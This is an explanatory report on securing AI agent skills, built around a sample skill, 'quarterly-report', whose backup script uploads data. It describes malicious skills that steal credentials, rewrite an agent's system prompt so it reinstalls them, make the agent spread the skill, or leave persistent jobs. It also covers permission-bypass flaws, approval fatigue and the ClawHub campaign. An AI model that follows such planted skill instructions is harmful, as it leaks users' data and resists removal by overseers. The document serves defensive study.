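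*Harnessing Agent Skills* (2026) describes a similar separation, in which a skill can declare what it needs but the host's policy determines what it may do. The same skill can then work at companies with different tools, passwords and approval rules. However, people have to keep the skill's declarations and the policy consistent. If IT moves the backup server without updating the policy, legitimate uploads stop. If IT leaves an old address in the policy and a stranger later registers it, the policy will allow company data to be sent to that stranger.

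Ordinary software should compare the addresses, because a model that receives the policy as text may disregard it. Software can match an address exactly, but a rule against uploading confidential documents requires a person or another model to judge what is confidential. The company also has to keep the policy file where the agent can't write to it, because some of the malicious skills that Guo and colleagues found rewrote the agent's standing instructions.

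Users of dots, OpenAI's always-on agents, can set their own rules, and a separate check takes place before an agent acts, according to OpenAI's *How we build safety, security, and privacy into dots* (2026). A checker that never reads the skill gives an attacker less opportunity to persuade it, but it still needs to know which servers the company has approved.

### The case against strict refusal

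Telling agents to refuse every instruction from an outside author would stop a malicious upload, but it would also make them ignore Northgate's report layout and its method of totalling sales. *RuntimeTickets* therefore sets a two-part goal for any defence: it must prevent the malicious skill's harmful effect without preventing what the skill's "benign twin" does for the user. Achieving only one part is worth little, because a defence could do that by blocking or allowing every skill.

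Askell and Carlsmith write in *Claude's Constitution* that unhelpfulness is "never trivially" safe. An agent that skips every upload could harm a firm that must keep copies of its reports, especially if it doesn't report skipping them. Too many refusals may also lead employees to bypass the check by pasting the upload instruction into a prompt. This gives the instruction the user's authority, even though the employee may know no more about the server than before.

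If an agent skips a backup, an employee can usually make it later, but nobody can recall stolen figures, so some instructions justify more caution than others. An agent can safely follow a stranger's advice on column order, because a mistake is visible and easy to correct. Before it sends files outside the company, deletes data or changes its own settings, it should find authority for the action somewhere other than the skill. Schmotz and colleagues similarly recommend context-aware authorisation for actions with outside effects. Without this authority, the agent can still finish the rest of the task and tell the user what it left undone.

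### Authorising quarterly-report

By installing quarterly-report, the customer let Northgate decide how the agent builds a report, but not where the customer's files go. The agent's software should check the customer's policy file for the upload address in `backup.py`. If IT has listed that address for sales reports, the upload may go ahead. If not, the agent should save the PDF, skip the upload and tell the user, who can ask IT whether the server belongs to the company.

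## Limiting what a skill can do while it runs

A malicious skill approved by mistake does less damage if the agent lacks permission to carry out the skill's instructions. On many agents, a skill can use every permission the user has given the agent, so one mistaken approval can expose all the files and passwords the agent can reach. In a safer design, software outside the model checks each file access, command and network connection against a list of what the task needs, regardless of which text suggested the action. If a photo-renaming skill can open only the photo folder and can't use the network, a malicious version could ruin the photos but couldn't steal the user's tax records.

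### Sandboxes and tool settings

A company can run the agent in a sandbox and choose which folders the agent's programs may read or change and which servers they may contact. The operating system blocks any other access, even if the model follows a malicious instruction or a script contains code that nobody has read.

Skills that share a sandbox also share its permissions. If a payroll skill needs the salary folder and a currency skill needs the internet, a sandbox that serves both would let either one send salary data over the internet. Jiang and colleagues list three ways to assign sandboxes: one for each skill, one for each session, or one for each level of trust. A sandbox for each skill gives the tightest limits but takes the most effort to set up.

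Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls sandboxing safe but high-maintenance, because someone has to configure each new capability. That effort may explain why sandboxes are uncommon. Wang and colleagues found in *Can Agents Trust Their Skills?* that none of the 11 open-source agents they examined turns one on by default. However, Claude Code showed 84% fewer permission prompts when actions inside a sandbox could run without asking, according to an Anthropic figure cited in *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026).

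In Claude Code, the `allowed-tools` field in SKILL.md only loosens permissions, so it can't replace a sandbox. Anthropic warns that "a skill can grant itself broad tool access". Qwen Code also converts the field into automatic approval rules, while the agent Pochi treats it as a restriction. An author who uses the field to limit a skill in one agent may therefore loosen its permissions in another.

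Claude Code has a separate field, `disallowed-tools`, that does remove tools while a skill is active. The restriction ends when the user sends the next message, but the skill's text stays in the context. A malicious author would also leave the field out. Deny rules in the company's own settings are more useful because they cover every skill and every prompt. Another setting stops skills from running shell commands before the model reads their text, and an administrator can prevent users from changing that setting.

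Rules that allow tools are often too broad. A rule that allows Python allows any Python program, including one that deletes files or contacts a server. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), nearly half of Claude Code's active command-line users had written a rule to pre-approve shell commands by June 2026, and many of those rules covered Python or a similar interpreter.

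### What current agents enforce

Wang and colleagues tested whether agents check text from a skill before acting on it. In their definition, such text may reach an operation that uses the agent's authority only if at least one of these conditions holds:

- The software has validated the text for that operation.
- The user has consented to this kind of use.
- The software that makes the permission decision can still tell where the text came from.

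If none of these conditions holds, the result is a trust failure. For example, if a skill names a file and the agent opens it, that is a trust failure unless the agent had checked that the file was in the project folder, the user had agreed to let skills choose files, or the permission check had a record that the name came from a skill. The last condition is weak because an agent could keep that record and still approve everything.

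The team traced 1,566 routes through the agents' code from skill text to sensitive operations. They then generated test skills, each with a unique marker, and ran them with the model DeepSeek-V4-Flash. They counted a flaw only if the marker reached the operation by the expected route and the run caused a visible harmful effect. Of the 104 flaws they confirmed, 49 let a skill run commands, 27 disclosed files and 22 changed files. The other six involved network requests or injected code.

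Those runs used permissive settings, which people often choose when they leave an agent to work alone. Eight of the agents also had stricter approval settings, so the researchers repeated 89 of the attacks with those turned on.

| Agent | Flaws with permissive settings | Flaws with strict settings |
|---|---:|---:|
| OpenClaw | 24 | 22 |
| OpenCode | 17 | 0 |
| Hermes Agent | 16 | 1 |
| Kimi Code CLI | 12 | 6 |
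| Qwen Code | 8 | 1 |
| Cline | 7 | 0 |
| Pi Coding Agent | 3 | 1 |
| Mistral Vibe | 2 | 0 |

Of the 89 attacks, 31 (34.8%) still worked. In nine of these, the user's settings covered the action but the agent never checked them. Kimi Code CLI, for example, accepted rules that denied certain tools but failed to load those rules. In the other 22, the settings didn't cover the operation. OpenClaw, for example, could ask before running a command but not before reading or writing files. Of the 58 attacks that failed, the agent visibly blocked 40, and the other 18 may have failed by chance. A company can look for such gaps by setting a rule that denies an action and then telling the agent to take it.

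To see whether ordinary skills use these vulnerable routes, the researchers installed 633 real skills on compatible agents and made 2,963 test runs. In 743 runs (25.1%), text from the skill reached a sensitive operation through a vulnerable route. The skills in those runs weren't necessarily malicious, because a legitimate skill that gives the address of a weather service would use such a route when the agent contacted that address.

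An attacker could change the web address a skill uses. Wang and colleagues altered copies of 15 skills that had used a vulnerable route, mostly by replacing a web address with their own server's. Ten copies needed changes to at most two lines. All 15 attacks worked, and one sent the researchers a full set of login details. They chose skills that already contained a suitable address, so the result doesn't show how often such attacks would work on skills in general.

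Agent software that took a skill's origin into account used it only to grant permission. OpenClaw has a setting that automatically trusts programs bundled with an installed skill. Qwen Code's automatic approvals come from the skill's own file, and Pochi classes loading a skill as a read-only action that needs no approval. In each case, text that a stranger may have written faces fewer checks because it arrived as a skill. Wang and colleagues recommend keeping a record of the text's origin until the agent acts on it, so that the permission check can be stricter for text from a skill.

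### Metere's trust schema

Metere (2026), in *Skills as Verifiable Artifacts*, proposes that an agent's software should treat every skill as untrusted code until someone has verified it. Metere works at Enclawed, and the design comes from the open-source agent software of the same name. It represents a skill as

Skill = (*M*, content, *σ*)

Here *M* is the manifest, a file of facts about the skill. The content is SKILL.md with its scripts and reference files, and *σ* is a signature over both. The manifest has five fields:

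| Field | What it records |
|---|---|
| Label | The skill's security classification |
| Capabilities | Each kind of action the skill intends to take, and its target |
| Signer | The trusted key that signed the skill |
| Version | A number that only rises, so that nobody can pass off an old version as current |
| Verification | How well someone has checked the skill's behaviour |

The capabilities come from a fixed vocabulary. For example, `fs.read(path)` means reading files in a certain folder and `net.egress(host)` means contacting a certain server.

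The verification field has four possible values. A skill is *unverified* if nobody has vouched for what it does, even if it is signed. It becomes *declared* when a trusted signer has examined the content and attests that its effects stay within the listed capabilities. A *tested* skill must also pass runs in which several agents try to take destructive actions. The *formal* level requires a machine-checked proof that the skill stays within its capabilities. Metere describes this level as aspirational for now.

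When the agent starts, and before it reads any outside input, its software makes these checks in order:

1. Read the manifest, and reject it if a required field is missing or an unknown one is present.
2. Find the signer in the company's list of trusted keys.
3. Check the signature against the manifest and content.
4. Check that the signer may sign skills with this security classification.
5. Check that the person running the agent may use skills with this classification.
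6. Check that the signer has the authority to grant the stated verification level.
7. Register the skill's capabilities and level with the gate, the program that decides on each action.

If any check fails, the software doesn't load the skill. The sixth check stops an author from simply labelling a new skill "tested". After loading, neither the skill nor its level can change for the rest of the session. If the agent tries to edit a skill's files, the gate prompts for a decision and logs the attempt. An edited skill must be verified again.

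The gate lets skills at every level take reversible actions without a prompt, but its treatment of irreversible actions depends on the skill's level and capabilities. An action is reversible if the software can restore the previous state by itself, for example by holding a change to a file in memory until the operation has succeeded. Sending an email is irreversible, and so is deleting a file from a server that the software doesn't control.

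### Counting the approvals

Suppose a clean-up skill takes 12 irreversible actions. It deletes ten old files from a folder listed in its manifest and sends two emails that aren't in the manifest. If the skill is unverified, a person has to approve all 12. At the other levels, the gate approves the ten declared deletions automatically.

Metere gives two different rules for the emails. The section on capabilities has the gate deny any action missing from the manifest, whatever the skill's content asks for. In the descriptions of the levels and the gate, an undeclared action goes through the normal decision process and may reach a person. The number of approvals depends on which rule the software follows:

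| Level | Undeclared actions go to a person | The gate denies undeclared actions |
|---|---:|---:|
| Unverified | 12 | 10 |
| Declared | 2 | 0 |
| Tested | 2 | 0 |
| Formal | 2 | 0 |

Under the stricter rule, the skill never sends the two emails. This rule is probably the better default for an agent that works unattended. An honest author can add the emails to the manifest and have it signed again, but a person who gets an unexpected request mid-task may approve it just to finish the work.

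A skill gets the full reduction in approval prompts at the declared level, where the evidence is one signer's reading of the skill. Testing or proof gives a company better grounds for trusting the skill but doesn't reduce the prompts any further. A company that wants fewer prompts therefore has little incentive to go beyond the declared level.

### Matching the log to what happened

The software logs each irreversible action in stages: the request, the decision and the result. Afterwards, it can compare the log with the files and other objects it monitors. Metere's rule is that the two must match one to one:

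*D* = *S*

Here *D* is the collection of changes that occurred, and *S* is the collection of actions the log records as approved and successfully executed. The comparison uses only each action's type and target.

If the log lists ten deletions but eleven files are gone, something deleted a file without going through the gate. If only nine are gone, the log lists a deletion that didn't happen. The rule also catches cases where the gate approved deleting one file but a different one was deleted. For tested and formal skills, the software compares the log with the missing files during the session and stops if they don't match.

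Metere simulated 27,000 runs and introduced a mismatch into 21,600 of them. The check found every mismatch and raised no false alarms in the 5,400 clean runs. The mismatches were kinds that the rule defines as errors, so this mainly shows that the software applies the rule correctly.

The rule misses harmful actions that the manifest declares and the gate approves. Suppose one of the ten deleted files was the only copy of a signed contract. The manifest allowed deletions in that folder, the gate approved this one, and the log recorded it accurately, so *D* still equals *S*. The rule also does not check the content a skill writes, so false figures in the right spreadsheet would pass. It also cannot detect data that leaves through a channel outside both the log and the monitored objects.

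A malicious skill can therefore still reach the tested level if its manifest lists the harmful capability. An attacker could declare a connection to their own server and rely on the signer not to check who owns it.

### Trust tiers

Jiang and colleagues propose a simpler scheme with four tiers. Each tier sets how much of a skill the agent loads and how freely it may act, whereas Metere's levels record how much evidence supports the skill. The closest matches are:

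| Tier | What the agent may do with the skill | Closest level in Metere's schema |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Metadata only | See its name and description | None |
| 2. Instruction access | Read its instructions | None |
| 3. Supervised execution | Act with approval for each action, or in a tightly limited sandbox | Unverified |
| 4. Autonomous execution | Act without asking, within set limits | Declared or higher, for declared actions |

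The second tier is hard to enforce. Once the model has read a skill's instructions, it can follow them with its ordinary tools, so the agent may act on a skill it was only supposed to read. Jiang and colleagues conclude that this tier really isolates a skill only if the software requires separate approval for any tool use.

One proposal would promote a skill from the third tier to the fourth after it had behaved reliably several times. This is risky because a skill with a hidden trigger could behave well until it is promoted. A user's past approvals aren't good evidence either. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of how software practitioners make permission decisions, warns that repeated approval may come from habit or fatigue rather than growing trust.

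### Approval fatigue

Any scheme that asks people to approve actions depends on how well they read the requests. Users of Claude Code approve 97% of permission prompts, according to Anthropic. Most of the requests are probably safe, so this figure alone doesn't prove carelessness. But the same users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents for approval, which suggests they look more closely at a plan than at a single command.

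Anthropic also ran an experiment with 1,053 paid professional testers. During a coding session, each tester saw one permission prompt in which the researchers had replaced the command with a clearly dangerous one. Only 143 testers (13.6%) rejected it. Auto mode, in which a classifier reviews the agent's actions, blocked 937 of the same commands (89%). The testers rejected only six commands that the classifier had allowed, so the two checks together would have stopped 943.

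The testers rejected about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Fewer prompts should therefore help, but the testers missed most of the dangerous commands even early in a session. Metere argues that verification makes human approval sustainable by reducing the number of requests. The testers' results suggest that the two remaining requests in the clean-up example would still be a weak defence.

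The testers may have been less careful than usual because they weren't working on their own projects. Anthropic also published the results to explain why it was making auto mode the default. Still, *Options, Not Clicks* (2026), a much smaller study, found similar habits. Only three of its 16 participants reported reading permission prompts carefully, and 13 used "Always Allow" simply to get rid of them.

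Approval prompts don't always show what an action will do. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports about agents and files, and found that user review contributed to the problem in 105. In 80 of these, the user had let the agent act without asking. In 31, including some of the same 80, the prompt was uninformative. For example, a request to run `python3 setup.py` looks routine, but approving it allows whatever the script contains.

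A prompt can instead describe the effect, such as the file an agent will send and the address that will receive it. *Approve What, Exactly?* (2026) tested designs that tie each approval to specific effects. With simulated approvers, the agent completed all 97 ordinary tasks in a benchmark, with an average of 0.75 prompts per task. According to the paper, approval protects only against the effects a prompt describes. In its model of fatigue, showing fewer prompts helped only if the remaining ones were the important ones.

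Narrower permissions can also make a careless click less dangerous. The tool in *Options, Not Clicks* limits what every "Always Allow" covers, for example to emails sent to addresses at one company. With the tool, participants granted such limited permissions 3.5 times as often as without it.

Auto mode avoids fatigue, but it relies on a model's judgement, which can be wrong. After the safety organisation Apollo Research attacked it with synthetic examples, Anthropic improved the classifier, and its miss rate on these attacks fell from 12% to 7%. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes themselves. A sandbox is useful with either kind of review because it can stop the agent from opening a folder even if the classifier or the user approves the action.

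### Tracking where data came from

A skill can stay within every limit on individual actions and still leak data. It might read a salary file, which the payroll task requires, and later send an email, which the user also allows. Odersky, Zhao and colleagues (2026) point out in *Tracking Capabilities for Safer Agents* that neither permission rules nor prompts reliably prevent this, because each step is acceptable by itself. To prevent the leak, the software has to detect that the email contains salary data.

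CaMeL, which Edoardo Debenedetti and colleagues introduced in 2025, tracks this by splitting the agent's work between two language models. The privileged model sees the user's request and descriptions of the tools, but none of the data. It writes a short program for the task:

```python
notes = read_file("meeting-notes.txt")
summary = quarantined_model("Summarise these notes", notes)
send_email("maria@customer.example", summary)
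```

The quarantined model reads the notes but has no tools. If the notes contain an instruction to email a stranger, that model may put the instruction in its summary, but the program has no step that would carry it out. The software that runs the program also records where each value came from. The record shows that `summary` came from `notes`, so a policy can stop the email if Maria isn't allowed to read the notes.

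In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) found a security gap when several CaMeL agents work together. One agent read a database containing a malicious instruction, and another put the database text into a request to a third. The third agent treated the whole request as the user's instruction and sent job applicants' details to an outside address. Their extended version of CaMeL, multi-CaMeL, sends instructions and data between agents through separate channels.

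Five models each faced 949 attacks. On average, 12.9% of attacks succeeded without CaMeL, 0.2% when each agent used CaMeL separately, and none with multi-CaMeL. The success rate without CaMeL varied widely between models, from 36.1% against GPT-4.1 to 1.5% against Claude Fable 5 and zero against GPT-5.5. The attacks came from a fixed benchmark, so attackers who adapted to the newer models might do better.

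With protection, the agents also completed fewer tasks. On a separate benchmark of industrial maintenance tasks, CaMeL lowered the completion rate by an average of 21.6 percentage points, and multi-CaMeL lowered it by a further 3.2. The two strongest models lost 13.4 points with CaMeL and less than one more with multi-CaMeL. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) had described CaMeL's performance as comparable to an unprotected agent's, but that was on AgentDojo, which was an easier fit because CaMeL's designers had used it for a single agent. Most of the failures occurred because the privileged model had to write the program before seeing any data. If a file shows that the task needs another step, an ordinary agent can add it, but a CaMeL agent can take that step only if its program already allowed for it.

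*SPA* (2026) separates the effect of planning first from that of tracking data. With planning alone, four attacks (0.4%) succeeded. Adding rules about where data came from stopped those four but cut the completion rate from 53.0% to 29.0%. The rules often rejected plans for using untrusted data in sensitive actions, which many ordinary tasks require. To pay a bill, for example, an agent must use the amount and account number on the bill.

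*APPA* (2026) reduces this cost by guiding the agent to a permitted way to continue after the software blocks an action. None of 720 attacks succeeded, and the agents completed 64.2% to 76.7% of tasks. Without protection, they completed 90.0% to 92.5%, but 30.0% to 39.5% of attacks succeeded.

| Protection | Successful attacks, before and after | Effect on completed tasks |
|---|---:|---:|
| CaMeL in each agent | 12.9% → 0.2% | 21.6 points lower |
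| Multi-CaMeL | 12.9% → 0.0% | 24.8 points lower |
| *SPA*, data rules added to planning | 0.4% → 0% | 53.0% → 29.0% |
| *APPA* | 30.0–39.5% → 0% | 90.0–92.5% → 64.2–76.7% |

The tests differed too much to rank the systems, but all of them show a considerable drop in completed tasks. Odersky and colleagues report no significant drop with another approach. Their agent writes programs in Scala, whose compiler can track which parts of a program have access to files or the network. Classified data arrives in a protected container, and the agent can process it only with functions that have no such access. If a program might leak the data, the compiler rejects it before it runs. People still have to decide which data is classified, and the protection depends on the compiler and its supporting library being correct.

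None of these results shows how well data tracking would stop a malicious skill. If the privileged model reads a skill to plan the task, a malicious step could become part of the trusted program. A policy that limits where certain data may go could still stop that step, whoever wrote the program. Such policies may be the most useful part of CaMeL for skills, but Peters-Gill and colleagues tested CaMeL without them, and the attacks were in the data the agents read.

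### Limiting quarterly-report

To run quarterly-report, the agent needs to read the sales exports, run `build_tables.py` and write a PDF. A sandbox that allows only this would make `backup.py` fail without affecting the report. If the company wants the backup, it can add the one server address it has approved. In Metere's schema, Northgate would also have to declare that address. But if a signer accepted Northgate's address without checking who owned the server, the gate would allow every upload without a prompt, and the log would match the declaration.

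## Withdrawing trust from a skill already in use

A skill can look safe when a company installs it and turn out to be malicious months later. The company then has to stop the skill, find out what it did and undo the damage. Deleting the skill's folder isn't enough, because that doesn't stop a program the skill has started or recover a password it has stolen. Registries face the same problem on a larger scale. ClawHub removed hundreds of malicious skills in February 2026, but copies stayed available elsewhere.

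### The response, step by step

A company that learns one of its skills is malicious should work in roughly this order:

1. Find every machine and agent that has the skill.
2. Block the skill's hash and its publisher.
3. Turn off automatic updates from the same source.
4. Revoke the keys and access tokens that the skill could have used.
5. Work out what the agent did while it had the skill.
6. Look for changes left in the agent's memory, its settings and the computer.
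7. Replace every password and key that the skill could have read.

A company can find the skill quickly only if it already keeps an inventory. Trent (2026), in *How to Keep the AI Agent Skills Inventory Honest*, recommends a table that gives each skill's owner, source, hash, permissions and last review date. A spreadsheet is enough for a small team. Employees install skills without telling anyone, so larger companies need a program that searches their machines for unlisted ones. The search should use hashes as well as names. In the Paperclip campaign, Zenity Labs found the same malicious setup document in seven folders, and a single hash would have matched all seven.

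A hash block stops only exact copies. A publisher block also covers later versions, but attackers can open new accounts. Blocking the servers a skill contacts also helps, because attackers often reuse them. Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, found one server from the February campaign still in use more than three months after its exposure. The strongest block is an allowlist, which lets agents load only approved skills. A company can then withdraw a skill everywhere by deleting one entry.

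Revoking a key stops it from working, and the company should do this early because a thief can use it at once. It should issue new keys only on a clean machine, because malware that is still running may steal those too.

Before deleting anything, the company should save a copy of the skill and the logs. Zenity Labs advises searching network logs for requests to the attacker's server, especially uploads, and matching them with traces on the machine. If the malicious program ran, the company should treat both the agent and its computer as compromised. It should replace the credentials even if it can't tell whether the program ran.

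Malware may have run even if its file is gone. One Paperclip loader deleted its program after 60 seconds. On a Mac or Linux computer, that program looked for credentials in 127 places, so replacing only the password the skill needed would leave many others exposed.

### Why deleting the folder may not be enough

Some effects of a skill continue after the user deletes its files. VirusTotal (2026) describes a skill called `better-polymarket` that gave an attacker remote control of the user's computer through a connection that could stay open after the agent had finished its task and exited. Unit 42 describes skills that posed as automatic updaters and scheduled a job on the computer. The job kept contacting the attacker's server after the user had removed the skill.

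Other changes are in the agent itself, such as the session hook that Guo and colleagues found. The Next Web's *Malicious AI ‘skills’ turned agents into credential thieves, at scale* reports a skill with instructions for the agent to rewrite its system prompt so that it would reinstall the skill if anyone deleted it. Another skill replaced Claude's built-in skill for creating skills with a copycat, which a responder who looked only for unfamiliar names might miss.

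The effects can also reach other people. VirusTotal found instructions in the skill `wake-up` meant to make the agent spread the skill. After an incident like this, the company should check what the agent posted or sent and warn whoever received it.

Removal is easier if the installer lists its changes before making them. OWASP's *Skill Development Best Practices* gives an example of such a list, which names the hooks, servers, instruction files and settings the installer will touch and the backups it will make. A responder can undo the changes by working through the list in reverse. But a malicious installer's list can be incomplete, so the company should also compare the machine with a backup the company made before the installation. If an unknown program ran with the user's full permissions, erasing the computer and reinstalling its software is safer than trying to find every change.

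### The Update Framework

A registry also needs to be able to withdraw a skill in a way that an attacker can't reverse. If the registry signs its catalogue with a single key, anyone who steals the key can put the malicious skill back. An attacker who controls a mirror doesn't need the key, because the mirror can keep sending users an old catalogue that still lists the skill.

The Update Framework (TUF) is an open design for distributing software that protects against both attacks. As Nesbitt explains, it divides the signing among four roles with separate keys:

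| Role | What it signs | Where the key is |
|---|---|---|
| Root | Which keys are valid for the other roles | Offline, used about once a year |
| Targets | Which files exist, and their hashes | Offline |
| Snapshot | Which version of the catalogue is current | Can stay offline |
| Timestamp | A short-lived statement that the snapshot is fresh | Online |

To withdraw a skill, the registry signs a new list of files that omits it, along with a snapshot with a higher version number and a new timestamp. An installer that has received snapshot 42 will reject snapshot 41. This rollback protection stops an attacker from bringing back the old list. If a mirror holds back the new snapshot, the old timestamp soon expires and the installer stops trusting the catalogue.

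The timestamp key is the easiest to steal because it is online. A thief who has it can't add a skill or change a hash, but can keep renewing the timestamp on an old snapshot. This could hide a withdrawal until the snapshot reaches its own expiry date, so that date shouldn't be far off. Keeping the targets key offline slows removals, because someone has to fetch it before the registry can remove a skill.

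TUF can also require signatures from several keys. The installer accepts a file only if

*v* ≥ *k*

Here *v* is the number of different authorised keys with a valid signature on the file, and *k* is the threshold. Suppose Ana, Ben and Chloe each hold one root key, and the threshold is two. An attacker steals Chloe's key and signs a root file that names the attacker's own key as the targets key. The file has only one valid signature, so installers reject it. Signing twice with Chloe's key doesn't help, because each key counts only once.

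Ana and Ben then sign a new root file that replaces Chloe's key. TUF requires enough signatures from both the old list of keys and the new one, and their two signatures satisfy both. Once an installer has the new file, it no longer accepts signatures from the stolen key.

With a threshold of one, the attacker could have appointed new keys and removed Ana's and Ben's. The attacker couldn't have signed anything with a threshold of three, but the owners couldn't have replaced Chloe's key if she had lost her only copy. If each key has a 5% chance of being stolen in a year, and the thefts are independent, the chance of at least two of the three being stolen is 3 × 0.05² × 0.95 + 0.05³, or about 0.7%. The thefts would be far from independent if all three keys were kept in one safe.

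TUF protects the catalogue but doesn't assess the skills in it. Withdrawing a skill from the catalogue stops new installations but leaves existing copies in place, unless the agent checks its installed skills against the current catalogue.

### The ClawHub campaign

The first known malicious skill in the campaign appeared on ClawHub on 27 January 2026, according to *ClawHavoc*, a report by the Chinese security company Antiy. A much larger wave began on 31 January, and the security company Koi made it public the next day in *ClawHavoc 341 malicious clawedbot skills found by the bot they were targeting* (2026). Oren Yomtov, a researcher at Koi, had checked all 2,857 skills on ClawHub with the help of an OpenClaw agent and validated each finding himself.

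Other researchers were investigating at the same time. OpenSourceMalware's *Malicious ClawHub Skills Target OpenClaw Users* (2026) reports that its team found its first malicious skill within minutes, and that many skills had the harmful command in plain text in the opening paragraph of SKILL.md. VirusTotal (2026) examined a single account, `hightower6eu`. *Technical Report* (2026) explains that Snyk's count of 76 excludes flagged skills its researchers had no time to review.

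| Source | Date in 2026 | What it counted | Count |
|---|---|---|---:|
| Koi | 1 February | Malicious skills among the 2,857 on ClawHub | 341 |
| VirusTotal | 2 February | Skills from `hightower6eu` | 314 |
| OpenSourceMalware | 3 February | Skills from seven accounts | 386 |
| Antiy | 5 February | Packages from 12 accounts in ClawHub's upload history | 1,184 |
| Koi | 16 February | Malicious skills found as ClawHub grew past 10,700 | 824 |
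| *Technical Report* | Early February | Skills confirmed by hand | 76 |

Antiy's total is the highest mainly because it includes packages that ClawHub had already removed. It exceeds OpenSourceMalware's by 798, and nearly all of the difference comes from three accounts. Antiy counted 323 more packages from `hightower6eu`, plus 390 from `sakaen736jih` and 60 from `moonshine-100rze`, two accounts that aren't on OpenSourceMalware's list. Antiy may also have counted several versions of one skill separately. OpenSourceMalware's total seems to include at least one skill that its own list marks as harmless.

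These figures don't measure how many different attacks or victims there were. `hightower6eu` published 28 copies of one fake updater under slightly different names, and Koi attributed 335 of its first 341 skills to a single campaign. The 60 packages from `moonshine-100rze` were still online on 5 February with 14,285 downloads, but nobody knows how many of those downloads led to an infection.

### What ClawHub changed

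ClawHub's operators removed most of the skills by hand in the first days of February and added a button for reporting others. The registry would automatically hide any skill that three users had reported. But each user could have only 20 reports open at a time, so hiding all 677 packages from `hightower6eu` this way would have taken at least 102 people. Antiy called the new measures necessary but far from sufficient.

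Later that month, OpenClaw announced that VirusTotal would scan every skill on ClawHub. The registry approves skills the scan finds benign, puts a warning on suspicious ones and blocks downloads of malicious ones. It also rescans active skills every day, which can catch a skill that becomes malicious after approval. OpenClaw said the scan was "not a silver bullet".

Attackers soon found a way around it. OpenSourceMalware's *Malicious ClawHub Skills Use External Websites to Hide in Plain Sight* describes 40 skills that contained no malicious code but directed users to install a tool from an outside website. The site, hosted on Vercel, was offline by 9 February. Its removal cut off the download for every copy of the 40 skills.

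Between February and May, Unit 42 found five more malicious skills that ClawHub hadn't blocked. OpenClaw deleted them and banned the accounts, and in June ClawHub announced that NVIDIA would also help screen skills. According to OpenClaw's *Moderation and Account Safety*, the registry can now hide or revoke a listing, ban its publisher and cancel the publisher's access tokens. Publishers can appeal. ClawHub doesn't repair other people's skills, so a user who finds an honest mistake in one has to contact its author.

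### Copies in other catalogues

OpenClaw backed up the whole ClawHub registry to a public GitHub repository, and OpenSourceMalware found that skills deleted from ClawHub stayed there. Many people cloned that repository, so they received malicious skills that ClawHub had already withdrawn. OpenSourceMalware raised this with OpenClaw several times in February without getting the files removed.

Li and colleagues call this problem post-takedown replication. It happens partly because catalogues overlap. *Context Matters* (2026) collected 238,180 different skills and found that many appeared in several marketplaces, mostly as links to the same GitHub repositories. Deleting a listing in one marketplace therefore leaves the others working. If GitHub deletes the repository, all the links to it fail, but forks and downloaded copies survive.

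A registry that removes a malicious skill should publish its hash so that other catalogues and companies can search for copies. Koi released a similar tool, Clawdex, which checks installed skills against Koi's list of malicious ones. Clawdex is itself a skill, and Koi later found fake security scanners among the malware on ClawHub, so users need to be sure they have the real Clawdex.

### Who can withdraw trust

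| | What it can see | What it can withdraw | Main incentives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open registry | Every upload, publisher account and download count | The listing and the account | Attract publishers, but avoid a scandal |
| Curated collection | The contents of each skill and each proposed change | The skill's place in the collection | Protect its reputation with limited reviewing time |
| Employer's private catalogue | Its own machines, logs and data | Installed copies, network access and credentials | Prevent losses without interrupting work |
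| Agent's vendor | Whatever its agents report back | The agent's ability to load the skill, if the vendor has built a block | Protect customers without breaking skills they rely on |

Only the employer can carry out the whole response, because it controls the machines and the passwords. But it sees only its own incidents and depends on others for warnings. A registry can warn everyone and stop new downloads, but users have to remove the copies they already have.

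Registries usually act once someone gives them evidence. Vercel and GitHub removed the Paperclip skills soon after Zenity Labs reported them, and all 157 malicious skills that Liu, Chen and colleagues reported were removed. Outside researchers found the skills in both cases. Registries have less reason to search for malicious skills themselves, because searching costs money and each discovery brings bad publicity.

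The vendor could reach the most users, for example by having every agent check a list of blocked skills when it starts. A mistake by the vendor would also do the most damage, because one wrong entry could stop work at thousands of companies. A vendor that publishes its own skills might be quicker to block a competitor's. Such a list needs published reasons, an appeal process and a way for an employer to override an entry.

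### Open publication and curation

Open publication lets people share skills that no curator would have thought to ask for. An accountant can publish a skill for one country's tax forms without persuading a committee that it is worth reviewing. Reviewing every skill would also be impractical. At ten minutes each, reading the million skills that Anthropic reported in October would take one person about 83 years of full-time work. Openness also helps defenders, since Koi could check all of ClawHub only because anyone could download it.

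Curation, which Trail of Bits favours, gives a company control over changes and makes withdrawal easier, because the curator of a short list knows what is on it. The drawbacks are delay and a narrower choice, and a curator's mistake affects everyone who relies on the collection.

A company can let employees search open registries for ideas but let agents install only from its own reviewed catalogue. Trent makes the same distinction between discovering a skill and approving it. Individuals without a security team would do better with a small collection from a publisher they already trust.

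### Plans for the standard

The Agent Skills standard provides no way to announce that a skill is no longer trusted. Since October 2026 it has been one of ten projects at the Agentic AI Foundation (2026), and Jones says a steering committee from several companies will guide it there. Engineers from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and other companies maintain it as individuals.

Anthropic proposed a three-part roadmap for the standard at the handover. Versioned releases would let an agent's maker state which version of the specification it supports, but wouldn't add version control to individual skills. A formal proposal process would let outsiders suggest changes, such as a field for a skill's hash or for the address of a list of withdrawn skills. The third part is security guidance for people who write and install skills.

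The day after the handover, KIberblick's *Agent Skills wechseln zur Linux Foundation* (2026) noted that the specification had no version number and the roadmap had no timetable. The project doesn't appear to have adopted any of the three parts by early December.

Changes to the standard could also affect plugins. *From Skills and Tools to Portable Agent Plugins* (Kirschner, 2026) explains that the Agent Plugins specification uses the SKILL.md format but has its own steering committee and is not a foundation project. A shared system for withdrawing skills and plugins would therefore need two groups to agree.

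### Withdrawing quarterly-report

Suppose a customer discovers in December that a stranger owns Northgate's "company backup server". The customer searches its machines for the folder hash `d27b…`, then blocks that hash, the repository `northgate/skills` and the server's address. It checks for scheduled jobs and changed settings, and uses the network log to find out which reports the agent uploaded. It can replace any password that `backup.py` could read, but it can't undo the exposure of the sales figures, so it has to assume that the stranger has read them and tell the people affected.
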